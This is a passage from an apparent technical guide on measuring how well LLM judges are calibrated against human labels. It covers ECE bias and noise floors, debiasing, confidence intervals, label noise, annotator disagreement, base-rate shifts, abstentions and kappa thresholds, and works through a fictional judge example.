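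Subramanian's best decision model had an ECE of 0.019 on 4,864 judgements. With ten evenly filled bins, the floor at that sample size would be 0.014, so chance could account for much of the 0.019. Claude Haiku 5.5 had an ECE of 0.056 on nearly the same pool, which is too high for chance alone to explain.

### Where the normal approximation fails

A common rule of thumb is that the approximation is reliable if a bin has at least five expected passes and five expected fails. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* also uses this rule. Four of the fictional judge's five bins break it. For instance, the 40 items at 0.95 have only two expected fails.

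The exact calculation uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal. It multiplies the gap for each possible number of passes in a bin by the probability of that number, then adds up the results. For the fictional judge, this gives 0.057 instead of 0.058, a small change because the approximation is too high in some bins and too low in others, so its errors partly cancel.

The formula can be inaccurate when bins hold only a few items. For a bin with one item at 0.95, it gives an average gap of 0.17, but the true average is 0.095. With one item at 0.5, it gives 0.40, although the gap is always 0.5. For fifty items in ten equal bins, the formula gives a floor of 0.14, and the exact value is about 0.145. A team with bins this small should use the exact sum or a simulation.

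### The bias is largest for the best judges

Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 items and 15 bins each time, and its ECE was consistently well above zero. They found that this upward bias is most severe for perfectly calibrated models. This is because chance can enlarge or shrink a large gap between confidence and accuracy, but can only enlarge a gap of zero.

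If the 20 items at 0.75 have a true pass rate of 0.75, the average measured gap is 0.076, and all of it is bias. If their true pass rate is 0.60, the true gap is 0.15 and the average measured gap is 0.157. The bias is only 0.007 in this case because chance rarely produces more than 15 passes.

It would therefore be wrong to subtract the noise floor from the fictional judge's ECE and report 0.110 − 0.058 = 0.052. If the pass rates in its table were the true ones, its true ECE would be 0.110 and its measured ECE on new samples would average about 0.117, a bias of about 0.007. The bias depends on the true ECE, which is unknown, so it could be anywhere from less than 0.01 to nearly 0.06.

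Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, measured the effect on a language model. They took the probabilities that DeepSeek-8B gave to male and female pronouns in WinoBias, a data set about gender stereotypes in occupations, and compared them with human labels. They then drew 100 random subsets of each size from the 771 items:

| Items | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
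| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The ECE on all 771 items was also 0.240, so the bias at 50 items was only 0.023, far below the floor of 0.14 that the shortcut gives for ten bins. A bias this small is expected when a model is badly calibrated. For this model, the scatter between samples matters more than the bias. Two teams with 50 labels each could easily measure 0.22 and 0.30.

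The last standard deviation in the table, 0.008, understates how much results would vary across new samples, because subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 items share most of their items. The usual correction for sampling without replacement raises it to about 0.013.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) also found in simulations that the bias shrinks as the sample grows and is larger for better-calibrated models. ECEs from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable. A small sample also makes the difference between a well-calibrated judge and a poorly calibrated one look smaller, because it inflates the well-calibrated judge's ECE more.

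### Simulating a perfectly calibrated judge

A simulation gives the noise floor without any approximation, and also shows how often chance alone would produce an ECE as high as the measured one:

1. Keep the judge's stated probabilities and the bins.
2. Give every item a simulated label, with the stated probability as its chance of being a pass.
3. Compute the ECE of the stated probabilities against these labels.
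4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. The average of the simulated ECEs is the noise floor, and the share that are at least as high as the measured ECE is the p-value.

Lane describes a related procedure called consistency resampling, which also redraws the stated probabilities from the sample. It can draw the labels using probabilities from an estimated calibration curve instead of those the judge stated.

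With only five groups, the fictional judge's p-values can be worked out exactly. The same procedure works for the average squared gap (the reliability term of the Brier score) and for the Brier score itself:

| Measure | Measured | Average if calibrated | Chance of a value at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.110 | 0.057 | 1.6% |
| Average squared gap | 0.0135 | 0.0072 | 12% |
| Brier score | 0.1605 | 0.1095 | 0.9% |

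Two of the three tests suggest that the judge is miscalibrated, and the third is inconclusive. The strongest evidence is the group at 0.95, where six of the 40 items failed. A calibrated judge would average two failures there and would have six or more in just 1.4% of samples. Squaring the gaps reduces this group's influence, because its gap of 0.10 is smaller than the gaps of 0.15 in the three middle groups. Two of those groups have only ten items each, and a gap of 0.15 is not unusual in a group that small.

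David Spiegelhalter proposed the Brier score test in 1986. If the probabilities are right, the expected score is the average of p(1 − p), and a judge that is too confident scores worse than that. The test is sensitive to overconfidence at the extremes but can miss a judge that is overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others. Since the tests respond to different faults, a team should choose one before looking at the results, so that it can't pick whichever test supports the conclusion it prefers.

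A high p-value does not show that a judge is calibrated, since 100 labels may be too few to detect a serious problem. Lane notes that with a large enough sample, a test will always reject perfect calibration, because no real model is exactly calibrated. A low p-value can therefore reflect miscalibration too small to matter.

### Choosing bins for a small sample

Using fewer bins lowers the noise floor but hides more real miscalibration. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* reports an example with 1,000 test cases. Going from 5 bins to 50 raised the measured ECE from 0.025 to 0.059, but nearly all of the increase was noise, because the noise floor rose from 0.019 to 0.056.

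At the other extreme, with a single bin, the fictional judge has an ECE of 0.080 and a floor of only 0.026. This is good evidence that the judge's average pass probability is too high, but we can't tell from one bin where on the scale the problem lies.

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation. They proved that computing a binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test labels and measuring how far the stated probabilities are from it. They call this the "fit-on-the-test" view of calibration. More bins make the curve more flexible, so it can overfit. Cross-validation fits the curve with different numbers of bins on part of the labels and keeps the number that best predicts the rest.

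The evidence on how to place the bins is mixed. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-count bins performed better than equal-width ones. In *V-ECE*'s benchmark, ECE with equal-count bins was statistically tied with the paper's own method, while equal-width bins did significantly worse. But *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* found that equal-count bins have a higher noise floor.

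The formulas explain part of the disagreement. With absolute gaps, a bin's contribution to the floor grows with the square root of the number of items in it, and for a given number of bins, the sum of these square roots is largest when every bin holds the same number of items. Roelofs and colleagues used squared gaps, so each occupied bin adds p(1 − p)/N to the floor, however few items it holds. Equal-width bins therefore have a higher floor when a few stray items occupy several bins in the middle of the scale, where p(1 − p) is largest.

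For a validation set of about 100 items, four or five equal-count bins are reasonable, so that no bin's gap depends on just one or two labels. The exception is a judge that returns so few distinct values that each can have its own bin. Either way, the noise floor should be computed with the same bins as the ECE.

The choice of estimator can affect which recalibration method is selected. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose a recalibration method for each of ten image classifiers. Ordinary ECE with equal-width bins led to the best method for three classifiers, while their own estimator, which uses an adaptive number of equal-count bins, did so for seven.

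### Removing the bias from squared gaps

No formula can completely remove the bias from ordinary ECE, however many labels it uses. *V-ECE* proves this with a judge that returns 0.5 for every item. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. The probability of each possible set of n labels is a polynomial in θ, so the average result of any estimator based on n labels is also a polynomial in θ. But |θ − 0.5| has a sharp corner at 0.5, and polynomials are smooth, so no estimator's average result can equal the calibration error for every θ.

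The squared error, (θ − 0.5)², is a polynomial, and two labels are enough for an unbiased estimate of it. Weather forecasters worked out the correction first: Bröcker, and Ferro and Fricker, published versions of it in 2012. It subtracts from each squared gap the amount that chance is expected to add:

debiased squared ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × [(o_b − p_b)² − o_b(1 − o_b) / (n_b − 1)]

Here o_b is the observed pass rate in bin b. For the fictional judge:

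| Pass probability | Squared gap | Expected from chance | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.0267 | −0.0042 | −0.0004 |
| 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.0267 | −0.0042 | −0.0004 |
| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0126 | 0.0099 | 0.0020 |
| 0.95 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 | 0.0027 |

The total falls from 0.0135 to 0.0043, so chance accounts for about two thirds of the original figure. Taking square roots converts these totals back to the scale of probabilities, where the typical gap falls from 0.116 to 0.066.

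The remaining miscalibration is almost entirely in the 60 items at 0.75 and 0.95. The gaps at 0.25 and 0.55 are slightly smaller than chance alone would produce, so their contributions are negative. These must stay in the sum, because setting them to zero would bring back the upward bias. If the total is negative, a team can report it as zero.

The correction is itself an estimate. None of the 20 items given a 0.05 probability of passing did pass, so the formula subtracts nothing for chance, although all 20 would fail in 36% of samples even if the judge were calibrated.

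Kumar and colleagues proved that debiasing reduces the number of labels needed to estimate calibration error to a given precision. With debiasing, that number grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in direct proportion to it. The errors that remain are positive in some bins and negative in others, so they partly cancel. The reduction is modest for a judge with only five bins.

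If nearly every item has its own probability, the items still have to be grouped into bins, because the correction requires at least two items per bin. Without any grouping, estimating ECE can become intractable. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that the number of labels needed can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs.

The method in *V-ECE* is designed to underestimate calibration error on average rather than overestimate it. It uses four fifths of the labels to learn whether the judge's probabilities are too high or too low at each point on the scale. On the remaining fifth, it averages the differences between outcome and probability, counting each as positive if it goes in the learned direction and negative otherwise. It repeats this for the other fifths. A direction learned from noise is as likely to lower the estimate as to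 raise it, so chance no longer inflates the result.

In the benchmark, versions of this method overestimated the true error in only 13% to 34% of trials, and the standard version's median estimate was 84% of the true value. But with 100 labels, the method would often learn the wrong direction and could miss much of the real miscalibration. The simpler debiased formula is easier to check at that sample size.

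### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

Intervals for complicated statistics are usually computed with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, computes the statistic on each, and uses the spread of the results. For ECE, this repeats the bias, because the bootstrap treats the observed gaps as the true ones. Those gaps already contain noise from the first sample, and resampling adds more.

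In the squared version, the debiased estimate for the fictional judge is 0.0043, the ordinary estimate is 0.0135, and the average over bootstrap samples is 0.0220. An interval taken directly from the bootstrap samples is therefore centred too high and may exclude zero even if the judge is perfectly calibrated.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, tested confidence intervals for calibration error on simulated samples of 100 items. For models with small calibration errors, the bootstrap's 90% intervals contained the true error much less than 90% of the time. Two general alternatives that also use parts of the sample reached the 90% target, but their intervals were wider than those from Sun and colleagues' own method.

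Their method starts from the debiased squared ECE, whose behaviour depends on whether the model is calibrated. For a miscalibrated model the estimate's random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, while for a calibrated one it shrinks faster. The procedure therefore treats zero separately:

1. Compute the debiased squared ECE and its standard error under the assumption that the judge is miscalibrated.
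2. Form an interval around the estimate, adjusted so that it contains no negative values.
3. Work out how high the estimate could plausibly be if the judge were perfectly calibrated.
4. Include zero in the interval if the estimate is below that level, and exclude it otherwise.
5. Take the square root of both ends to return to the scale of probabilities.

For the fictional judge, the estimate of squared ECE has a standard error of 0.0104 and a 90% interval from 0 to 0.021. On the probability scale, this corresponds to a typical gap of between 0 and 0.15. The interval is only a rough guide, because the theory assumes many bins and probabilities spread over the whole scale, while this judge gives only five distinct values. Still, it shows that 100 labels are too few to measure the size of the miscalibration precisely.

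The method used to compute a confidence interval can change the conclusion about whether a model is calibrated. Sun and colleagues estimated the calibration error of a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease at 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which implied that the model was miscalibrated. The interval from their own method ran from 0 to 8.3%, which is consistent with perfect calibration. The second interval is more credible because the bootstrap performed poorly in their simulations.

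### The Brier score is unbiased but still uncertain

The Brier score is an average over items, so its expected value is the same for 50 items as for 5,000, and it needs no noise floor or correction. Chance inflates its reliability term, but it inflates the resolution term by almost the same amount. The score subtracts resolution from reliability, so the two increases nearly cancel.

A single score is still imprecise. The fictional judge's 100 squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.264, so the standard error of the score is 0.264 / √100 = 0.026. A 95% interval around 0.1605 runs from 0.11 to 0.21. At a base rate of 54%, those ends correspond to skill scores of about 0.56 and 0.15, which would describe very different judges. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take about 670 labels.

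Most of the uncertainty comes from a few confident mistakes. Each failing item given a 0.95 probability of passing adds 0.009 to the score, so a sample with three more of them and three fewer passing ones would score 0.188.

The ordinary bootstrap works for the Brier score, as it does for other averages. To compare two judges tested on the same items, it is best to take the difference between their squared errors on each item and compute the standard error of the mean difference. The fictional judge's score is better than that of a constant forecast of 0.54 by 0.088, with a standard error of 0.025. One hundred labels are therefore enough to show that the judge does better than always forecasting the base rate, but not to estimate its score precisely.

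In experiments on combining the verdicts of many LLM judges, Li used the Brier score and the logarithmic score as the main measures, partly because they need no bins. Li repeated each experiment over 100 random splits of the labelled items, using half to fit the calibration method and half to test it. Because every split uses the same items, repeating the splits shows how much the result depends on the split but not how much it would change with a new set of labelled items.

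### Related items and repeated runs

All the formulas so far assume independent items, but items in validation sets are often related, for example when a judge checks five criteria for the same document or grades several answers to the same question. A single misreading of the document may make all five verdicts wrong, so five related labels provide less information than five unrelated ones.

For the average of equal-sized groups, the variance increases by a factor of

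1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of items per group and r is the correlation between items in the same group. Suppose that the fictional judge's 100 items came from 20 documents with five criteria each, and that squared errors on the same document had a correlation of 0.3. The factor would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error of the Brier score would rise from 0.026 to 0.039, and the 100 labels would be worth about 45 independent ones.

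To allow for correlation between items from the same document, a team can compute the average squared error for each of the 20 documents and treat those averages as the sample. If the documents contain different numbers of items, it can bootstrap whole documents instead of individual items. The noise floor is harder to correct, because a simulation that draws labels independently will underestimate it. A simple check is to pick one item at random from each document, compute the ECE and its floor on those 20 items, and repeat with other selections. Each selection leaves labels unused but avoids the false assumption that labels within a document are independent. For the debiased squared ECE, the team can rewrite the correction to compare only items from different documents.

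When a team splits its labels, it also has to keep related items together. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges against workers' ratings of AI output, kept all ratings of the same task in the same fold when it fitted and tested a correction. Otherwise, the correction could be fitted on one rating of a task and tested on another, which could make it look more accurate on new tasks than it is.

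Repeated runs raise a similar problem. If a team runs the fictional judge ten times on each of its 100 items, it has 1,000 probabilities but still only 100 labels. Treating the probabilities as 1,000 independent items would put the noise floor at 0.018, when it is still close to 0.058.

Repeated runs help measure the judge's own inconsistency, which is the subject of *Rating Roulette* (2025). If the judge's probability for an item varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the variation adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected Brier score compared with using the average probability. That is a tenth of the standard error from having only 100 labels. The effect on ECE is less predictable because a small change can move an item into another bin. The effect on accuracy is largest for items near the 0.5 cut-off.

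The team should measure calibration the same way it will use the judge. If it will run the judge once per item, it can compute the ECE and Brier score separately for each test run and report the average and the spread. If it plans to average several runs per item, it should average the same number of runs in the test before computing either measure.

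## How human labels and the choice of test cases affect the result

A well-calibrated judge can look miscalibrated, or a miscalibrated judge well calibrated, if some of the human labels are wrong or disputed, or if the labelled items differ from those the judge will score in use. Collecting more labels reduces sampling error but does not fix either problem.

### Random label errors look like overconfidence

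Suppose that a share q of the items in a group truly deserve a pass, and that each label is wrong with probability e, at random. The observed passes are then a mixture of passing items with correct labels and failing items with wrong ones:

observed pass rate = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q + e(1 − 2q)

If 10% of labels are wrong and the true pass rate is 0.95, the observed rate is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A judge that correctly rates these items at 0.95 therefore appears to be 9 points too high. Random errors pull every observed rate towards 0.5, so high probabilities look too high and low ones too low. For a perfectly calibrated judge that uses the fictional judge's five values equally often, the result is:

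| Pass probability | Share of items | Expected pass rate in the labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

The weighted average gap is 0.070, which is larger than this judge's noise floor of 0.058 on 100 items. Unlike the noise floor, the gap does not shrink as the sample grows.

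The Brier score gets worse too. Each wrong label swaps an item's squared error for the one it would have with the opposite label, so on average

Brier score with errors = (1 − e) × Brier score + e × Brier score with every label reversed

Suppose the fictional judge's 100 labels are all correct and someone then flips 10% of them at random. The judge's Brier score would rise on average from 0.1605 to 0.9 × 0.1605 + 0.1 × 0.6205 = 0.2065, and its skill score would fall from 0.35 to 0.17. Most of the drop comes from lower resolution, which is multiplied by (1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels flipped, or 0.64 in this case. The judge would look somewhat less calibrated and much worse at separating good items from bad ones.

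Real labelling errors are seldom this symmetrical. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* uses a more general formula, with a for the chance that a failing item gets a pass label and b for the chance that a passing item does:

observed pass rate = a + (b − a)q

A strict labeller who wrongly fails 10% of good items and never passes a bad one has a = 0 and b = 0.9. This labeller passes 85.5% of the items that a calibrated judge scores 0.95 and 4.5% of those it scores 0.05, so the judge looks lenient. The fictional judge has roughly this pattern, and we can't tell from the labels alone whether the judge is too generous or the labellers are too harsh.

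Even this formula assumes that the error rate in the human labels does not depend on the judge's score. If people and the judge accept the same fluent but wrong answers, these shared errors make the judge look better than it is.

### Correcting for label errors, and the risk of recalibrating without doing so

If the error rate is known, the first formula can be turned around:

estimated true pass rate = (observed pass rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

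*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a thesis on neural networks, uses this formula to correct the accuracy in each bin. With e = 0.1, the fictional judge's observed 0.85 becomes 0.94, so its most confident passes would be almost perfectly calibrated. But no item in the group at 0.05 is labelled a pass, so the formula gives that group a pass rate of −0.125. The thesis replaces impossible values with the nearest possible one, which would give the fictional judge an ECE of 0.070. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* leaves them unchanged, which would give 0.095. A negative rate may also mean that the assumed error rate is too high. If 10% of labels were wrong, at least one of the group's 20 failing items would probably be labelled a pass (the chance of none is 12%).

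A team can estimate the error rate of its human labels by having a senior reviewer recheck a random sample. When each item has three or more annotators, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* estimates each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone, using a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. This requires annotators to make their mistakes independently, because annotators who misread the rubric in the same way would agree with one another and look accurate.

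A majority vote helps under the same condition. If three independent annotators are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A true value of 0.95 then appears as 0.92.

Fitting a correction to faulty labels is riskier than measuring with them, because the correction changes the probabilities people will use. In the thesis, an uncorrected chest X-ray classifier had a calibration error of 4.6%. Recalibrating it on labels with 20% random errors raised its calibration error on clean test labels to 11.8%, while adding the noise formula to the same method lowered it to 1.5%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* found the same on four sets of tabular data with simulated annotators. On mortgage data, recalibrating to the annotators' average labels raised the ECE from 0.064 to 0.114, and allowing for the annotators' errors lowered it to 0.008.

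Recalibration on noisy labels typically makes a model underconfident, because the noise makes its correct confidence look excessive. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) shows that ECE can fail to reveal this shift. Models trained on clean labels were overconfident by 6.6 points, with an ECE of 7.0%. When 10% of the labels were randomly corrupted, a model was underconfident by 4.6 points, but its ECE was similar, at 6.4%. Both training and the final calibration step used the corrupted labels, so the experiment can't show which caused the change.

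### When annotators disagree and nobody is wrong

Careful people can keep disagreeing about whether a reply is helpful or offensive, because these questions may not have a right answer, unlike a factual question such as whether the reply gives the correct refund period. When they do disagree, the meaning of a calibrated probability depends on how the team combines their opinions into one label.

Take a group of items that 70% of all potential annotators would pass. The calibrated pass probability for these items is:

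| Reference label | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen annotator | 0.70 |
| Majority of three | 0.78 |
| Majority of five | 0.84 |
| Majority of a very large panel | 1.00 |

If 70% of people would pass each item in a set, a judge that returns 0.70 for every item is perfectly calibrated against the label of a randomly chosen person. It is underconfident by 30 points against the majority label, because the majority would pass every item. Calibration also depends on the size of the panel, so a calibrated judge can become miscalibrated when a team adds two annotators.

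*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that measuring calibration against the majority vote is fundamentally flawed for tasks on which people disagree. It proposes comparing the model's probabilities with the full distribution of human judgements on each item. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people find cyberbullying comments, cites the same objection.

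Recalibrating a model on majority labels can worsen its calibration against individual annotators' labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial data set with two clear clusters and one ambiguous cluster, where annotators split 70 to 30. They trained a network on majority labels and recalibrated it on them with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number. Its ECE against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but its ECE against labels drawn from individual annotators rose from 6.3% to 9.6%. The majority labels left out the disagreement over ambiguous items, so recalibrating on them pushed the network's probabilities towards certainty.

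On four larger benchmarks, two of which used simulated disagreement, recalibrating to the full spread of opinion cut the second kind of ECE by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. One randomly chosen annotation per item worked about as well as the full distribution for temperature scaling. The individual standard therefore requires fewer labels per item than it might seem to. A team needs many opinions on an item to know how people divide on it, but ECE uses only the average within a group of items, which single random labels estimate without bias.

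The choice between individual labels and a single agreed label should depend on how the verdict will be used. If the rubric has a right answer, disagreement is mostly error, and a majority or a senior reviewer's decision is the better reference. If the team wants to know how users will react, individual labels are better because a majority label discards the differences between users' reactions. Individual labels raise the Brier score, however. When 70% of an item's labels are positive, even a judge that correctly returns 0.70 scores 0.21 on it.

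Researchers can't tell error from disagreement by looking at the votes alone. If ten annotators split nine to one, the one may have been careless or may actually disagree. Asking the same people again some weeks later gives some evidence, because careless mistakes are less likely to be repeated than considered opinions.

### When one rater would accept either verdict

A single rater may also find both "pass" and "fail" reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the instructions force such raters to pick one.

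Suppose three of ten raters would only pass an item, three would only fail it, and four would accept either label. The pass share is 0.3 if those four choose "fail" when in doubt and 0.7 if they choose "pass", even though their opinions are the same in both cases. An LLM judge that chooses the opposite label when in doubt would seem badly calibrated against these raters, although it agrees with them about which labels are reasonable.

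The alternative to forced choice is to let raters select every option they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the selected options a response set. They took 11 rating tasks from existing data sets, on properties such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity, and had commercial LLMs rate each item ten times in both formats. The human ratings existed only as forced choices, so they assumed a probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis over a range of values for that probability.

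They then picked the best judge under each of several agreement metrics and tested it on two practical tasks: matching people's decisions about which outputs to block, and estimating how many outputs have a given property. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

The judges differed widely in how they rated cases they were unsure about. For the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a judge who gave a negative rating would also have accepted a positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. One forced-choice metric ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo highest on this task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates of the share of summaries that were fluent. Using the metric to choose a judge would have added 0.28 to the error in that estimated share.

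The 31% is weak evidence about any current judge, because these judges are old and the human response sets came from a model rather than from people. The mechanism does not depend on the age of the judges or the source of the response sets. Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the doubt where possible, for instance with a clearly defined "maybe" option. Otherwise they advise collecting response sets. They found that collecting both response sets and forced choices for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit when the other ratings were forced choices.

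### A different base rate changes what 0.75 should mean

Teams often build validation sets with equal numbers of passes and fails, although most real outputs pass. A judge calibrated on the balanced set will be miscalibrated on real outputs.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the ratio of passes to fails. Bayes' theorem gives, for the items at any one score,

odds of a pass = (frequency of this score among passing items / its frequency among failing items) × odds of a pass overall

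If the kinds of passing and failing items stay the same, changing the share that pass changes the overall odds of passing but not the likelihood ratio at each score. A calibrated 0.75 on a balanced set means odds of 3 to 1. If 90% of items pass instead, the overall odds rise from 1 to 9, so the odds at this score rise to 27 to 1, and the calibrated probability becomes 27/28, or about 0.96.

| Calibrated at a 50% base rate | Calibrated at a 90% base rate |
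|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 |

The second row matters most because items that the judge would fail with some confidence now pass three times out of four. Even odds of passing now correspond to an old score of 0.10 instead of 0.50.

Sensitivity and specificity do not change under this assumption, so Lee and colleagues can use them to correct a pass rate when the two data sets have different base rates. Accuracy, kappa, ECE and the Brier score generally change.

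The assumption can easily fail. If the pass rate rose because developers improved the tested model, the remaining failures may be subtler and get higher scores. Or the mix of tasks may have changed while the pass rate at each score stayed the same. In that case 0.75 is still right, and the correction would introduce an error. A team can test the assumption by labelling a few dozen recent items near one score and counting how many pass.

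### Reweighting a sample with extra failures

Real failures may be so rare that a random sample would contain only a handful, so a team may oversample them. It then has to weight each item to restore the real proportions.

Suppose the fictional team drew its 54 passing and 46 failing items separately, from a population where 90% pass. Each passing item gets a weight of 0.90/0.54 = 1.67 and each failing item 0.10/0.46 = 0.22:

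| Pass probability | Weighted share of items | Weighted pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.080 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 0.55 | 0.080 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.217 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.580 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

ECE rises only slightly, from 0.110 to 0.125, but the judge's pass probabilities, which were mostly too high on the raw sample, would be mostly too low in real use. The weighted Brier score is 0.091, slightly worse than the 0.090 of a constant forecast of 0.90. The weighted accuracy of 0.89 is also just below what a judge would get by passing everything.

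These weights are right only if the team selected items by their true label. That is hard to do before anyone has labelled them, so teams more often oversample items that the judge failed. The weights must then depend on the judge's verdict. If the judge passes 90% of real items, each of the 70 passes in the sample gets a weight of 0.90/0.70, and each of the 30 fails gets 0.10/0.30. This changes the size of each score group but not its pass rate. ECE becomes 0.118, and the judge is still too generous.

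The same 100 labels can indicate that a judge's probabilities are too high or too low, depending on how the team picked the items. Without a record of how the validation set was sampled, readers can't tell which is true.

Unequal weights also reduce precision. The equivalent number of equally weighted items is commonly approximated as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For the first scheme this gives 66, so estimates about the whole population lose the benefit of a third of the labelling effort.

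### Abstentions change the question

Rao and Callison-Burch show with one invented table how much depends on the treatment of "cannot assess":

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Human: fail | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

| Treatment | Items | Accuracy | Kappa |
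|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude if either abstained | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count as fail | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third class | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Excluding abstentions measures how often the judge is right when both it and the human give an answer. This equals its accuracy on all items only if abstentions are unrelated to difficulty, which is unlikely. Counting abstentions as fails suits a product that blocks whatever the judge can't assess. It also lowers sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.67 and raises specificity from 0.67 to 0.73. The third treatment also measures whether the judge and the human agree on which items are impossible to assess.

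The way a team handles abstentions also changes the calibration figures. Suppose the fictional judge had abstained on the ten items it scored at 0.55. If the team excludes those items, the judge's ECE is 0.106 and its accuracy is 0.80 on the remaining 90. If the team instead records them as fails with a pass probability of 0, ECE is 0.135 and accuracy is 0.78 on all 100. Treating "cannot assess" as a third class would require the judge to state a probability for it too.

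Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting coverage, the share of items with a committed answer, next to any figure that excludes abstentions. Otherwise a judge can improve its score by abstaining on the hard items. Human abstentions need a separate count, because people tend to abstain when the criterion is ambiguous, while judges usually abstain because the submission lacks the information they need.

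### Opposite errors in subgroups

A judge may be too generous on one kind of item and too strict on another. Suppose it assigns a pass probability of 0.80 to 50 billing replies, of which 48 deserve a pass, and to 50 medical replies, of which 32 do. The pooled ECE is zero because 80 of the 100 replies deserve a pass, but the probability is off by 0.16 within each subgroup.

Narrower bins can expose errors that cancel inside a wide bin, but they don't help here because the billing and medical replies have the same stated probability. The Brier score doesn't expose the problem either, because it is 0.160, the same as for a calibrated probability of 0.80. A judge that returned 0.96 and 0.64 for the two subgroups would score better, at 0.134.

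*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports a real case with average scores instead of probabilities. One metric penalises an agent for asking customers for unnecessary confirmation. On telecom calls, in the setting where the agent had no information about the user, the human score was 0.36, and the reported ratio implies about 0.17 for GPT-4.1. On retail calls, the human score was 0.45 and GPT-4.1's was about 0.68. Averaging the two domains gives 0.41 for the human and 0.42 for the judge, which would look like near-perfect agreement because the differences run in opposite directions and nearly cancel.

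The method of combining agreement across a rubric's criteria also affects the result. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a case where one common, easy criterion has a kappa of 0.9 and a rare, hard one has 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55.

For each subgroup, the average pass probability minus the observed pass rate is a better first test than a separate ECE. With only 20 or 30 labels per subgroup, chance alone would make the ECE large enough to hide real miscalibration. Chance does not push the difference upward, and its sign shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low. For the 50 medical replies the difference is 0.16. If the true pass rate were 0.80, the standard error would be 0.057, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 replies the standard error would be 0.089, and the same difference would be inconclusive.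 The team should also choose the subgroups before it sees the results, since at least one of 20 arbitrary subgroups is likely to look miscalibrated by chance.

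## Fixed thresholds and comparisons with human annotators

After measuring a judge, a team has to decide whether the result is good enough. It can use a fixed cut-off, such as a kappa of 0.6, or check whether the judge does as well as a human annotator.

### Where the kappa bands come from

The best-known scale for kappa comes from a paper about diagnosing multiple sclerosis. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed the records of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans. Two neurologists had each sorted these patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful. To describe the results in consistent terms, Landis and Koch gave each range of kappa a label. Douglas Altman's 1991 statistics textbook kept the ranges but changed some of the labels:

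| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | poor | (none) |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | slight | poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial | good |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | almost perfect | very good |

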